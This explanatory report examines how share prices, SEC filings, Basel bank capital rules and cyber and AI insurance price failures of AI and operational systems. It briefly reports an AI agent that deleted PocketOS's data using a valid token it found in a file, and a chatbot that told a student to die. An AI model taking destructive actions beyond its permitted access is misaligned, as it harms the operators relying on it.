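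Small companies' shares fell further than large companies' did. Much of the difference may arise because the same loss is a larger share of a small company's value, so it doesn't show that investors judge small companies more harshly. It does mean that any one failure tends to lower share prices least at the companies whose systems reach the most people.

A large company can still lose a lot of market value if a failure changes what investors think of its main business. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value, according to *RealHarm* (2025), a review of failures in language-model applications. Although the error hurt nobody, investors probably took it as a sign that Google was falling behind, because Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its own search engine a day earlier.

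*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the largest average loss, an abnormal return of −21%, but its sample of five US financial companies is also the smallest. One extreme case can dominate an average of five. Knight Capital's shares fell by 70% between the day before its failure and the day after its rescue, and one fall of that size among the five would account for 14 of the 21 percentage points.

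### Why the averages are fragile

Most event studies cover only a few days, and investors can change their minds later, as they did about CrowdStrike. A longer window would capture such a recovery, but also more unrelated news. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 2% a day, the average abnormal return over 120 independent failures has to reach about 0.5% in a two-day window, or about 3.3% in a four-month window, to be statistically significant.

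Researchers can also underestimate the noise in share prices. Shares move more than usual, up or down, on days with important news. Suppose a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2% on quiet days but 4% on the day of a failure. If researchers use the 2% figure, an average fall of 0.5% across 100 failures is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which looks like a clear result. If they use the 4% figure, it is only 1.25 standard errors, which could easily be chance. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* corrected for this problem, and for the tendency of shares to move together, in data from 2012 to 2022. Unlike earlier research, it found no statistically significant abnormal returns across the market. The effects reported in studies of AI failures could also weaken after these corrections.

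The benchmark can also distort the measured loss. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that news about one AI company can move the index that researchers compare its shares with. If a failure lowers a developer's shares by 5% and an index of similar companies by 3%, the abnormal return is only about −2%, although shareholders lost 5%. If the developer's rivals gain instead, the method exaggerates the loss.

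Finally, researchers mostly learn of failures from the press. Suppose 1,000 failures occur and newspapers report 100 of them. Each reported failure costs shareholders 1% of the value of their shares, and the other 900 cost them nothing. An event study of the reported failures will find an average loss of 1%, but the average over all failures is 0.1%. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a manager deciding how much to spend on prevention.

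### Which harms companies warn investors about

Company filings offer evidence that doesn't depend on share prices. The SEC requires listed companies to describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Under this standard, called financial materiality, a harm to outsiders is material only if it could cost the company money. The filings are therefore a rough guide to which harms companies expect to pay for.

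Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these warnings with what later went wrong:

1. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026.
2. Language models labelled each incident with one of 24 types of risk and identified the companies that had provided or deployed the system. A human coder checked a sample of 100 and largely agreed.
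3. The researchers collected 18,229 filings by 328 of these companies and labelled the passages about AI risks with the same 24 types.
4. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next filing.

Two incidents at Alphabet in November 2024 show how incidents are matched to the risks disclosed in company filings. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings already covered that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no filing before or after mentioned that type of risk. The news sites lost readers and revenue, but Google had little reason to expect that this would cost it money.

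Companies had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents. In half of these cases (950), they did not disclose the type of risk involved either before or after the incident. In 99, they disclosed it only afterwards.

| Kind of incident | Risk never disclosed, all years | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security flaws | 33% | 19% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use and jobs | 59% | 30% |
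| Harms to society at large, such as disinformation and concentrated power | 98% | 96% |

Disclosure has improved for every kind of harm except harms to society at large, for which it has barely changed. This gap appears within individual companies, so differences in how much companies disclose don't fully explain it. Alphabet had disclosed the risk beforehand for 66% of its system failures but for none of its harms to society, and the pattern was similar at Meta and Microsoft. Randomly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year produced advance disclosure for 29% of harms to society, compared with the actual figure of 1%.

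Even when companies warned of system failures, they mostly described risks to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations, the matching passages named only the company as the party that might be harmed.

### Why missing disclosure does not prove missing cost

Allmendinger and colleagues observed what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them. A company may have paid for an incident without ever naming that type of risk in its filings, perhaps because they covered it under a general heading such as product defects.

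A real cost can also go unnoticed at a large company. Suppose a company that earns $100 billion a year pays $20 million to settle claims over a faulty AI system. That is 0.02% of its profit, so few investors would care, and the company can reasonably not disclose it. This may be why Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of 72.

The reverse inference is no more reliable, because warnings take almost no effort to write. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI. Of the incidents that companies covered both before and after they happened, 45% led to no change in the relevant passage and another 44% led only to general changes.

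*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) used a stricter search, looking for 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies in their filings over the following 12 months. The companies had specifically described four of the incidents and disclosed only a legal consequence of three more. These seven mostly involved financial losses or formal legal action. They included failures at the property company Zillow, which lost about $304 million on homes it had bought with the help of a pricing algorithm, and at GM's Cruise, which reported an effect of about $478 million.

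More severe incidents were not detectably more likely to appear in the filings. Two of the 42 severe incidents did, compared with five of the other 265, but these numbers are too small to rule out a real difference. If severity alone were enough for an incident to appear, far more than two of the 42 should have done so.

### Does the risk of failure make capital more expensive?

An investor who owns shares in 500 companies loses little when one company's AI fails. They will pay less for a company's shares if they expect failures to reduce its profits, but they have no reason to demand an extra return, or risk premium, for the uncertainty, because the other 499 holdings dilute it. They need a risk premium only for risks that affect many companies at once.

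In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles published between 2016 and 2025 to build daily measures of news about AI risks, covering privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. To test which of these risks are priced, Shen estimated how strongly each US share moved with unexpected changes in each measure, then compared the later returns of the most and least sensitive shares.

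Only misinformation news carried a reliable premium. The shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49–0.57% a month more than the least sensitive, or about 6–7% a year, after adjusting for standard risk factors. The "misinformation" label is misleading, because the measure peaked mainly when newspapers covered AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act and US executive orders. Shen interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that policy was becoming clearer. On that interpretation, investors demand compensation for uncertainty about regulation rather than for the harm caused by false information.

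Shen couldn't get a separate measure of system failures from the news articles, and so couldn't test whether investors demand a premium for that risk. Shen expected no premium yet, because most failures so far have affected one system or company at a time. If that is right, a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million failure costs a listed company's shareholders only the expected $5 million a year. The owners of a small trading firm, with most of their wealth in one business, have reason to fear the same risk much more. Diversified shareholders may start to demand a premium if thousands of companies come to depend on the same few models, because one fault could then hurt many of their holdings at once.

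### Warnings can soften the blow

Companies may also be able to reduce the penalty for a failure by warning of the risk beforehand. Allmendinger and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Jiang, Neyland and two co-workers found that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company has already disclosed the risk.

Even if investors had already taken the risk into account, that would explain only part of a large difference. Suppose a disclosure convinces investors that there is a 10% chance of a $100 million loss. The company's value falls by $10 million at once, and by the remaining $90 million if the failure happens. The reaction to the failure is therefore only 10% smaller than it would have been without the disclosure. A much larger reduction would need another cause, such as better preparation at companies that disclose, or a lower risk of lawsuits from shareholders who say the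 company misled them.

Those lawsuits can be expensive. Bloomberg Law's *Big Stock Drops, AI Shape Trends in 2026 Investor Class Actions* (2026) quotes Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest as saying that AI cases made up a modest share of new investor suits in the first half of 2026 but an outsized share of the alleged losses. Shareholders bring these suits to recover money for themselves, not for the people an AI system harmed. The suits push companies to describe their risks more fully, which does not in itself reduce those risks.

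Investors may reward companies for disclosing AI risks. Wang and Yen (2023), in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found higher share prices at companies that disclosed these risks, and took this as a sign that investors value awareness of risk. But a company with a promising AI business also has more AI risks to disclose, so the higher prices may reflect the business rather than the disclosure.

### Harm, or harm that will cost the firm?

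The best evidence on severity comes from corporate misconduct more broadly. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026), in *Signalling ESG Misconduct*, studied 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents at 2,309 US-listed companies from 2007 to 2020. Share prices fell by an average of 0.08–0.12%, or $40–60 million for a company worth $50 billion. They fell further when an incident was severe, when an influential outlet reported it, or when it concerned an issue that an industry standard classes as financially important for that kind of company. Environmental incidents had a significant effect only if they were severe.

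Investors could react more strongly to severe incidents because they care about harm for its own sake, or only because severe harm attracts regulators and lawsuits that reduce profit. Separating the two motives would require cases of serious harm that the company was unlikely to pay for. The British fines that Armour and colleagues studied come closest, and investors imposed no reputational loss in those cases when the victims were third parties. Together with the filings and the ranking of AI failures, this makes expected cost the better explanation, although none of the AI studies tests it directly.

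If investors respond mainly to cost, public authorities can make them care about a harm by attaching a cost to it. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend this, and note that the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices. For a company with $400 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $28 billion, which is large enough to concern investors if they thought the EU would impose it.

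All of this evidence leaves out some of the most important developers. OpenAI is linked to more of the 9,001 incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, but the matching study had to exclude both OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors usually put a public price on a private company only when it raises money. If it does so every six months, and its value varies as much as a share that typically moves 2% a day, its value will change by about 22% between rounds for reasons unrelated to any failure, which would hide a 2% penalty for one.

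## How bank regulators and cyber insurers price operational failure

Bank regulators and insurers price failures before they happen, whereas investors price them afterward. Regulators and insurers could therefore charge a firm less each year for failing less often, which would reward reliability even at companies whose shares aren't publicly traded.

Bank regulators have worked for decades on how to price operational failure. They classify software faults, mistaken payments, fraud and lawsuits as operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

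### What a bank's loss costs its shareholders

If a bank's market value falls by much more than the bank lost, shareholders already have a strong reason to demand fewer failures, and regulators have less need to add a penalty. *The market value impact of operational loss events for US banks and insurers* (Cummins, Lewis and Wei, 2006) studied 403 events at listed banks and 89 at listed insurers, each costing at least $10 million, and found that market value fell by significantly more than the announced loss. The conference slides *The Market Value Impact of Operational Risk Events* (Cummins, Lewis and Wei, 2005) put the fall at $3.60–5.30 for each dollar a bank lost and about $2.70 for each dollar an insurer lost.

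These multiples depend heavily on the size of the banks in the sample. The slides also give the losses and the share-price falls as percentages of each bank's market value:

| US banks | Median event | Average event |
|---|---|---|
| Operational loss | 0.6% | 4.3% |
| Abnormal fall in the share price over 11 days | 0.85% | 1.12% |

Judging by the medians, the fall was about 1.4 times the loss, but the average fall was only about a quarter of the average loss. The dollar figures look so different because the average bank in the sample was worth $29.5 billion, so a 1.12% fall cost its shareholders $330 million, while the average loss was $70 million.

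Perry and de Fontnouvelle (2005), in *Measuring Reputational Risk*, avoided this problem by measuring both the loss and the fall in the firm's value as a share of its market value. They collected 115 losses that financial firms around the world announced between 1974 and 2004. They kept only losses that came as a surprise, with an amount announced at the time or soon after, which ruled out every lawsuit. They also subtracted an assumed 35% from each loss for tax. If investors expected no wider consequences from a loss, a loss of 1% of a firm's value should have lowered its share price by 1%.

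When a loss had an outside cause, such as theft by a stranger, the fall in the firm's market value was about equal to the loss. For internal fraud, the fall was 2.4 to 3.0 times the loss, depending on the number of days counted. Across all 115 events, it was about 1.5 times the loss, which is not statistically distinguishable from one. Gillet, Hübner and Plunus, in *Operational Risk and Reputation in the Financial Industry*, also found significant falls, using 154 events at European and US firms between 1990 and 2004.

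A faulty trading program is an internal failure but not a fraud. Perry and de Fontnouvelle tested internal failures other than fraud separately and found no clear sign that market value fell by more than the loss itself. Internal fraud made up nearly 40% of their sample and outside causes about another 40%, so this group was probably small, and the test could have missed a moderate reputational loss. But the result matches the rough calculation for Knight Capital, whose business lost almost exactly as much value as the trading error cost it after tax. Investors seem to treat fraud as evidence about how a firm is run, and an honest error more as a one-time expense.

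The larger multiples that Cummins and colleagues found also mostly concern conduct. The most important category in their data was mistreatment of clients, and their examples include brokers who colluded over share prices and insurance agents who deceived policyholders. They found larger losses at firms with strong growth prospects, perhaps because a loss uses up money that such a firm would have invested profitably. That could also apply to fast-growing AI companies, though less to those that can easily raise more money.

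Both studies compare the share price with the bank's own loss, so they leave out harm that the bank never paid for. They also examine one loss at a time rather than a bank's record over many years, which regulation takes into account.

### The Basel formula

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the major economies, sets international standards for bank capital. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders and can absorb losses. A bank keeps the capital it is required to hold, but shareholders usually expect a higher return than lenders, so a higher requirement raises the bank's costs.

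Under the previous standard, the largest banks could estimate their operational risk with their own models. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *OPE25 Standardised approach* replaced those with one formula:

capital = BIC × ln(e − 1 + (LC/BIC)^0.8)

BIC, the business indicator component, measures size. It starts from a bank's income from interest, services and trading, averaged over three years, and takes 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of the rest. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. The second half of the formula is the internal loss multiplier, where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If LC equals BIC, the multiplier is ln(e), which is 1.

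Suppose a bank has a BIC of $1 billion, which corresponds to a business indicator of about $6.9 billion if we treat dollars and euros as equal.

| Average yearly losses | LC | Multiplier | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.54 | $541 million |
| $50 million | $0.75 billion | 0.92 | $921 million |
| $67 million | $1 billion | 1.00 | $1,000 million |
| $100 million | $1.5 billion | 1.13 | $1,132 million |
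| $200 million | $3 billion | 1.42 | $1,417 million |
| $400 million | $6 billion | 1.78 | $1,777 million |

A bank that cuts its losses from $100 million a year to $50 million can therefore hold $210 million less capital. If capital costs 5 percentage points a year more than borrowing, holding less of it saves the bank about $10.5 million a year, which adds about a fifth to the $50 million it saves from lower losses.

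The capital saving arrives slowly. In the first year after the bank halves its losses, its ten-year average falls only to $95 million, and its required capital falls by $18 million. The full saving takes ten years. A single large failure likewise stays in the average for ten years and then drops out. If a bank that normally loses $50 million a year suffered an extra loss the size of Knight's, $461 million, it would need about $196 million more capital for a decade. At the same 5%, that would cost it roughly $98 million in total. (Knight was a broker, so the formula did not apply to it.)

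### Which losses count

The formula counts only losses that reach the bank's own accounts, including legal settlements, repairs and money set aside for expected claims. It therefore doesn't correct for costs that fall on others, though in principle it could. A customer's loss counts only if the bank compensates the customer. If a supplier pays for a failure in work the bank outsourced to it, that cost doesn't count either.

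In the worked example from the first section, halving an agent's failures cost the firm $1.5 million a year but saved it only $0.5 million. Increasing that saving by a fifth would bring it to about $0.6 million, so the firm still wouldn't make the investment. The formula makes the losses a firm already bears somewhat more expensive, but it gives the firm no reason to reduce the losses it doesn't bear.

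Near misses don't count toward the average. Citigroup's mistaken $81 trillion credit produced no loss to record, although the error revealed a lot about the bank's controls. The average also excludes events that cost less than €20,000, and national supervisors can raise that threshold to €100,000 for larger banks.

A formula based on recorded losses gives banks a reason to record fewer of them. To counter this, the Basel standard does not allow a multiplier below 1 for any bank with poor loss data. A bank with heavy losses could still benefit from keeping poor data, because its multiplier would otherwise be well above 1, so supervisors may impose a higher multiplier on banks with poor data. Supervisors can also let a bank exclude an old loss that is no longer relevant, such as one from a business it has sold, but the Basel Committee expects this to be rare.

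### Where a good record makes no difference

The Basel standard lets each country set the multiplier at 1 for all its banks. A bank's capital for operational risk then depends only on the size and mix of its business. Regulators have split on whether to do this, according to the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* kept by ORX, an association that studies operational risk. The table combines the tracker's entries with the latest US proposal.

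| Jurisdiction | Start of the new rules | Does a bank's loss record affect the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2023 | Yes |
| Singapore | 2024 | Yes, optional for smaller banks |
| Switzerland | 2025 | Yes |
| India | No date given | Yes, except for smaller banks |
| Australia | 2023 | No |
| European Union | 2025 | No |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| United States | Not final | No, under the 2026 proposal |

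In 2023, US regulators proposed a multiplier, never below 1, that would have raised a bank's capital requirement for a bad record but not lowered it for a good one. In March 2026 they rescinded that proposal and issued another without a multiplier, as the law firm Debevoise explains in *Federal Banking Agencies' Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a requirement based on business volume, with adjustments for activities such as investment management where losses have been lower. Under the new proposal, a bank could therefore hold less capital for being in a safer line of business, but not for being safer than its competitors in that line.

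The new approach would be compulsory only for the largest US banks, currently nine holding companies. The regulators estimate that this approach and changes to other capital rules would together require those banks to hold about $130 billion of top-quality capital against operational risk, 15% more than now, according to Debevoise. The rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, but Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected to finish them shortly, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

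Regulators have respectable reasons for ignoring the loss record, and ORX summarises those of Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority. Rare, very large losses are poor predictors of other rare losses. A loss from nine years ago may come from a business the bank has since changed. The formula also responds weakly to very large losses. In the table above, doubling yearly losses from $200 million to $400 million raises the required capital by only 25%. The British regulator prefers to set extra requirements bank by bank, so a supervisor can still decide to require more capital from a bank with a poor record.

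The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, welcomed lower requirements for banks with few losses, but objected that fixing the multiplier at 1 turns the rule into a tax that grows with a bank's size.

Research at the Federal Reserve supports the institute's position. Filippo Curti and Marco Migueis found in 2023 that a bank's past losses help predict future ones, even after controlling for many of its financial characteristics, according to the Risk Accounting Standards Board's *Comment on Operational Risk Measurement, Supervisory Evidence, and Forward-Looking Risk Sensitivity* (2026). They think past losses reflect things that are otherwise hard to see, such as the quality of a bank's controls. They also found that the number of past losses is generally a better predictor than their size.

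That last finding counts against both the Basel formula and the decision to drop the multiplier. The formula adds up the dollar value of losses, so a bank with one loss of $50 million and a bank with 1,000 losses of $50,000 get the same multiplier, although the second bank's record is probably a better guide to its future losses. Regulators could have counted failures instead of ignoring the loss record. Such a count would suit automated agents, which repeat the same tasks so often that even a fairly low failure rate produces many failures.

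The Risk Accounting Standards Board, a private body that promotes standard ways of measuring operational risk, wants regulators to go further and test whether they can observe controls directly. In its example, a formula based on income treats two payment systems alike because they earn the same, even though one is well tested and the other runs on ageing software with unresolved audit findings. The board proposes collecting facts such as test results, near misses and overdue repairs, at first only for study and not to set capital requirements. Its caution is sensible, because a bank that could lower its capital requirement by reporting good test results would have a reason to choose easy tests.

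### What cyber insurers charge for

Where the Basel formula uses a bank's losses, it subtracts whatever an insurer has paid. An insured failure therefore has less effect on the bank's required capital. That leaves the insurer to reward prevention, which it can do by charging careful clients less.

Cyber insurance covers losses from computer attacks and, in some policies, from malfunctions. It can pay for the client's own losses and for claims that others bring against the client. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019), in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, looked at how US insurers decide what to charge, using policies and price schedules filed with state regulators. The methods varied surprisingly, according to the abstract of an earlier version, which Schneier (2017) reprinted in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*:

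- Many policies had a simple flat rate based on the expected loss.
- Others adjusted the price for the client's revenue or assets, its industry, and the terms of the policy, such as the most the insurer would pay.
- The more sophisticated ones also took account of specific security measures, which clients described in questionnaires.

Only the last method rewards a client for being more careful than a similar company. Pricing by revenue and industry has a rational basis, because a hospital with a million patient records has more to lose than a small furniture maker, but it charges otherwise similar hospitals the same regardless of how careful they are.

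Part of the reason is a lack of data. In 2019, the Chicago Fed contrasted cyber insurers' short record of losses with the long history of accidents available to car insurers. Monroe and Boer (2019), in *Cyber Risk Insurance Update*, add that the risk keeps changing. Even ten years of claims would be of limited use if attackers had changed their methods halfway through.

A client's own record can't fill the gap either, because serious failures are too rare. Suppose a careless firm has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million loss, and a careful one has a 1% chance. Over five years, the careless firm has a 90% chance of making no claim and the careful firm has a 95% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them.

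### Careless clients and departing ones

In slides about the same research, *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues raised two doubts about whether insurance improves security. One was moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will pay for the loss. The other was whether insurers can tell risky clients from safe ones. If they can't, they face adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients are the most eager to buy.

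Both problems show up in the example of the two firms. The careless firm's expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it could halve that by spending $40,000 a year on better monitoring. Without insurance, it would spend the $40,000 to save $50,000. With full insurance priced only on its size and industry, the firm saves nothing by monitoring better, so it doesn't buy the monitoring.

Insurers usually respond with a deductible, the part of each loss that the client pays itself. A $500,000 deductible would restore only $5,000 a year of the incentive to monitor, because the monitoring removes a 1% chance of having to pay it. The deductible would have to be at least $4 million of the $5 million loss to justify the monitoring by itself, and few firms would want a policy that covered so little. Raising the premium after a claim has a similarly small effect. An increase of $50,000 a year for three years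 after a failure adds only $1,500 a year to the value of the monitoring.

As in Shavell's model, the problem largely disappears if the insurer can check whether the firm has installed the monitoring. The insurer can then reduce the premium by $50,000, and the firm gains $10,000 a year from the monitoring.

Adverse selection arises if the insurer can't tell the two firms apart and charges both the average of their expected losses, $75,000. The careful firm then pays $25,000 more than its own expected losses. It may still buy the policy, because a $5 million loss could ruin it, but it has a reason to choose less cover or none. If the careful firms leave, the insurer has to charge $100,000 to break even. Akerlof described the same process in the used-car market, where the buyer, rather than the seller, lacks the information.

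Insurers also create no incentives for firms without cover. The Chicago Fed reported that the share of companies with cyber insurance ranged from 66% in education to 27% among financial institutions. An uninsured bank still has good reason to prevent losses it would bear itself, but no insurer charges it for the harm it might do to others.

### Losses that strike many clients at once

Insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $5 million in a given year. It can expect 100 claims a year, costing $500 million. If the losses are independent, the total will be between $400 million and $600 million in about 95% of years, so a modest reserve is enough.

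Suppose instead that all 10,000 clients depend on the same software, and there is a 1% chance each year that it fails and every one of them makes a claim. The average cost is still $500 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other. It would go bankrupt long before it had collected enough in premiums to cover the loss. Monroe and Boer call this accumulation risk and list it among the obstacles to the growth of cyber insurance.

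Insurers can limit their losses by capping each policy, buying insurance of their own or excluding widespread failures, and some now exclude losses from AI. Caps and exclusions leave more of the loss with the client. Low policy limits are one reason most of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage were probably uninsured.

Correlated losses also weaken the link between a client's own reliability and its premium. An airline with excellent controls could still have lost the use of its computers on 19 July 2024 because of its supplier's mistake. A sensible insurer would charge the airline for depending on a widely used program, however well the airline ran its own systems.

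The airline pays that premium, although the software vendor could have prevented the failure. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually sue the vendor in the client's place, but it is bound by the client's contract with the vendor, including the cap on liability. Higher premiums would affect the vendor only if customers blamed its product for them and demanded a lower price, or if insurers charged less to clients of safer vendors. To set premiums that way, insurers would need evidence about vendors' failure rates, which they lack, as customers do.

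### Do insurers enforce good practice?

Insurers can refuse to sell cover as well as adjust its price. After heavy losses around 2020 to ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), many insurers demanded multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Companies that had put it off had to install it or risk losing their cover.

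Advocates of market discipline hope for this kind of response. The insurers were losing their own money, identified a cheap precaution, and imposed it on many companies without waiting for a new law. The precaution suited them unusually well because stolen passwords are a common way into a network and a client can say fairly clearly whether it uses the extra check. If the client answers falsely, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay.

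A company that barely meets a requirement like this gets the same cover as one that far exceeds it, so insurers reward further improvement only if premiums vary with security. Competition also limits how much an insurer can demand, because clients can look for another insurer with easier conditions. Insurers can demand the most just after large losses, when few of them are eager for new business.

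It is also hard to tell how much any one measure reduces claims. Companies that adopt an extra log-in check probably also install updates sooner and keep better backups, so comparing their claims with those of other companies would attribute the effects of these other practices to the check. An insurer would learn more by introducing a requirement for some clients earlier than for others, but a client attacked before its requirement took effect might reasonably ask why nobody had warned it.

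According to a UC Press book based on interviews, observation and industry documents, cyber insurers have in effect become regulators through the risk-management services they sell with their policies, but they have not effectively reduced breaches. The book also argues that these services lend legitimacy to the insurers' role. Breaches might have been more common without insurers, since attackers improve too. But an insurer can profit from a risk that stays high if its premiums are high enough, so it has less interest in prevention than talk of partnership suggests.

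The price schedules that Romanosky and colleagues studied predate the ransomware losses, and insurers have probably paid more attention to security since. On the evidence here, though, most of the reward is for having particular safeguards, and little is for failing less often. A company with an unusually reliable system gets a lower price only if its reliability comes from something on the insurer's questionnaire.

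The questionnaire may cover the wrong risks for automated agents. One policy that IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes defines a computer attack as unauthorised access, malicious software or a flood of traffic meant to disable a system. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data used a valid token that it found in a file, so an extra log-in check for employees would not have stopped it. A client could answer every question about intruders correctly and still give its agents far too much access.

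## Insurance for AI agents: exclusions, new cover and prices

When an AI agent causes a loss, the company using it usually turns first to insurance it bought for other reasons. Most business policies neither explicitly cover AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent and that they have largely not priced it, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells AI insurance, so the finding suits its business. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the think tank CSIS, reports that the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also concluded that general liability insurers don't price AI risks.

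### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that US insurers can adopt. On 1 January 2026, three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI took effect. Carrier Management gives Verisk's description of them:

| Form | Insurance it changes | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
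| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

General liability insurance pays when a business hurts someone or damages their property. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Products and completed operations insurance covers harm from goods a business has sold or work it has finished.

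Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes injure the customer. CG 40 47 would exclude that injury, but CG 40 48 would not. Both forms would exclude a claim that the chatbot falsely called the customer a thief. The forms matter less for coding agents, because insurers had already excluded most losses of electronic data from general liability policies when they began selling cyber insurance separately.

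The US insurer W.R. Berkley went much further, writing an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover claims against a company's managers, over professional mistakes, or over the running of employee benefit plans. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which arguably covers an ordinary spam filter because it includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

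Berkley's proposed exclusion also applies to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because a plaintiff wrongly claimed that AI was involved. Jones Day, a law firm writing for policyholders, expects courts to read these exclusions narrowly, as they usually do.

Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain these exclusions. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. But a filing only gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion. AIG filed for one and said it had no plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms as Verisk's vice president of liability, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional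 policies.

*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND, gives the best overview. According to the summary in Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings* (2026), some insurers exclude AI, others expressly cover it, and the largest group has taken no position. RAND identified this last group by elimination and, like Verisk, has no data on how many insurers use the ISO forms. A policy that takes no position on AI leaves the client some chance of being paid but makes a dispute more likely.

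Two published tables of AI cover appear to contradict each other. The Geneva Association, the insurers' research body, adapted one from work by the broker Aon. It compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of corporate insurance and marks about 80% of the combinations as excluded. The other table, in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compares 55 AI threats with 26 products and exclusions. It counts 53% of the combinations as covered where insurers had taken any visible position.

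Much of the difference comes from what each table includes. Employment insurance isn't meant to pay for a stolen patent, so many of the Geneva Association's exclusions have little to do with AI. Leung and colleagues included policies designed for AI and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's marketing named it. They call their figure an upper bound and don't present it as a prediction of which claims insurers will pay.

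### Cyber insurers are mostly keeping AI in

Cyber insurers, by contrast, have mostly been clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions, according to Reuters interviews with eight executives at major companies, reported in Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, still pays when AI contributes to a conventional cyber incident. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes cyber policies as the most stable source of AI cover and policies for managers and employment claims as the most restricted.

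This helps a company attacked with AI more than one whose own agent goes wrong, because an agent can cause a loss without any intruder, as happened at PocketOS. Allen adds that cover may depend on how a policy defines "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover an agent's actions.

Some cyber insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, including for costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also drafting exclusions for agents. If insurers adopt Verisk's exclusions, the standard forms could soon exclude more agent losses than the January forms do.

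### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI failures, and their policies pay out under quite different conditions. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018. The vendor of an AI system guarantees its customers a certain accuracy or error rate, and Munich Re covers the vendor's liability if the system falls short. Munich Re did its own evaluation of one such system, a mortgage-screening tool, before insuring its performance.

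Suppose a vendor guarantees that its agent will process 95% of forms correctly, but it gets only 92% of 10,000 forms right. If the contract pays $20 for each form below the target, customers receive $6,000. Suppose another agent processes 9,999 forms correctly and deletes a database on the last one. Its success rate is 99.99%, so the guarantee pays nothing. This kind of cover rewards vendors whose agents make fewer everyday errors, which buyers can already judge fairly well, but does little about rare disasters.

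Armilla's policies cover a wider range of failures, including poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations, and pay up to $25 million per client. Armilla is an agency that writes policies on behalf of insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital. AIUC offers up to $50 million and ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. Its clients include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Testudo, another agency, pays only when someone sues a client over its use of generative AI.

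An insurance agency that writes an audit standard could make it strict or lax. If the audit is too easy, claims will rise. But an agency typically earns commission on the policies it sells, while the insurers behind it pay most of the claims, so it may be slow to notice the cost of lax audits. A profit share with those insurers would give it more reason to be strict.

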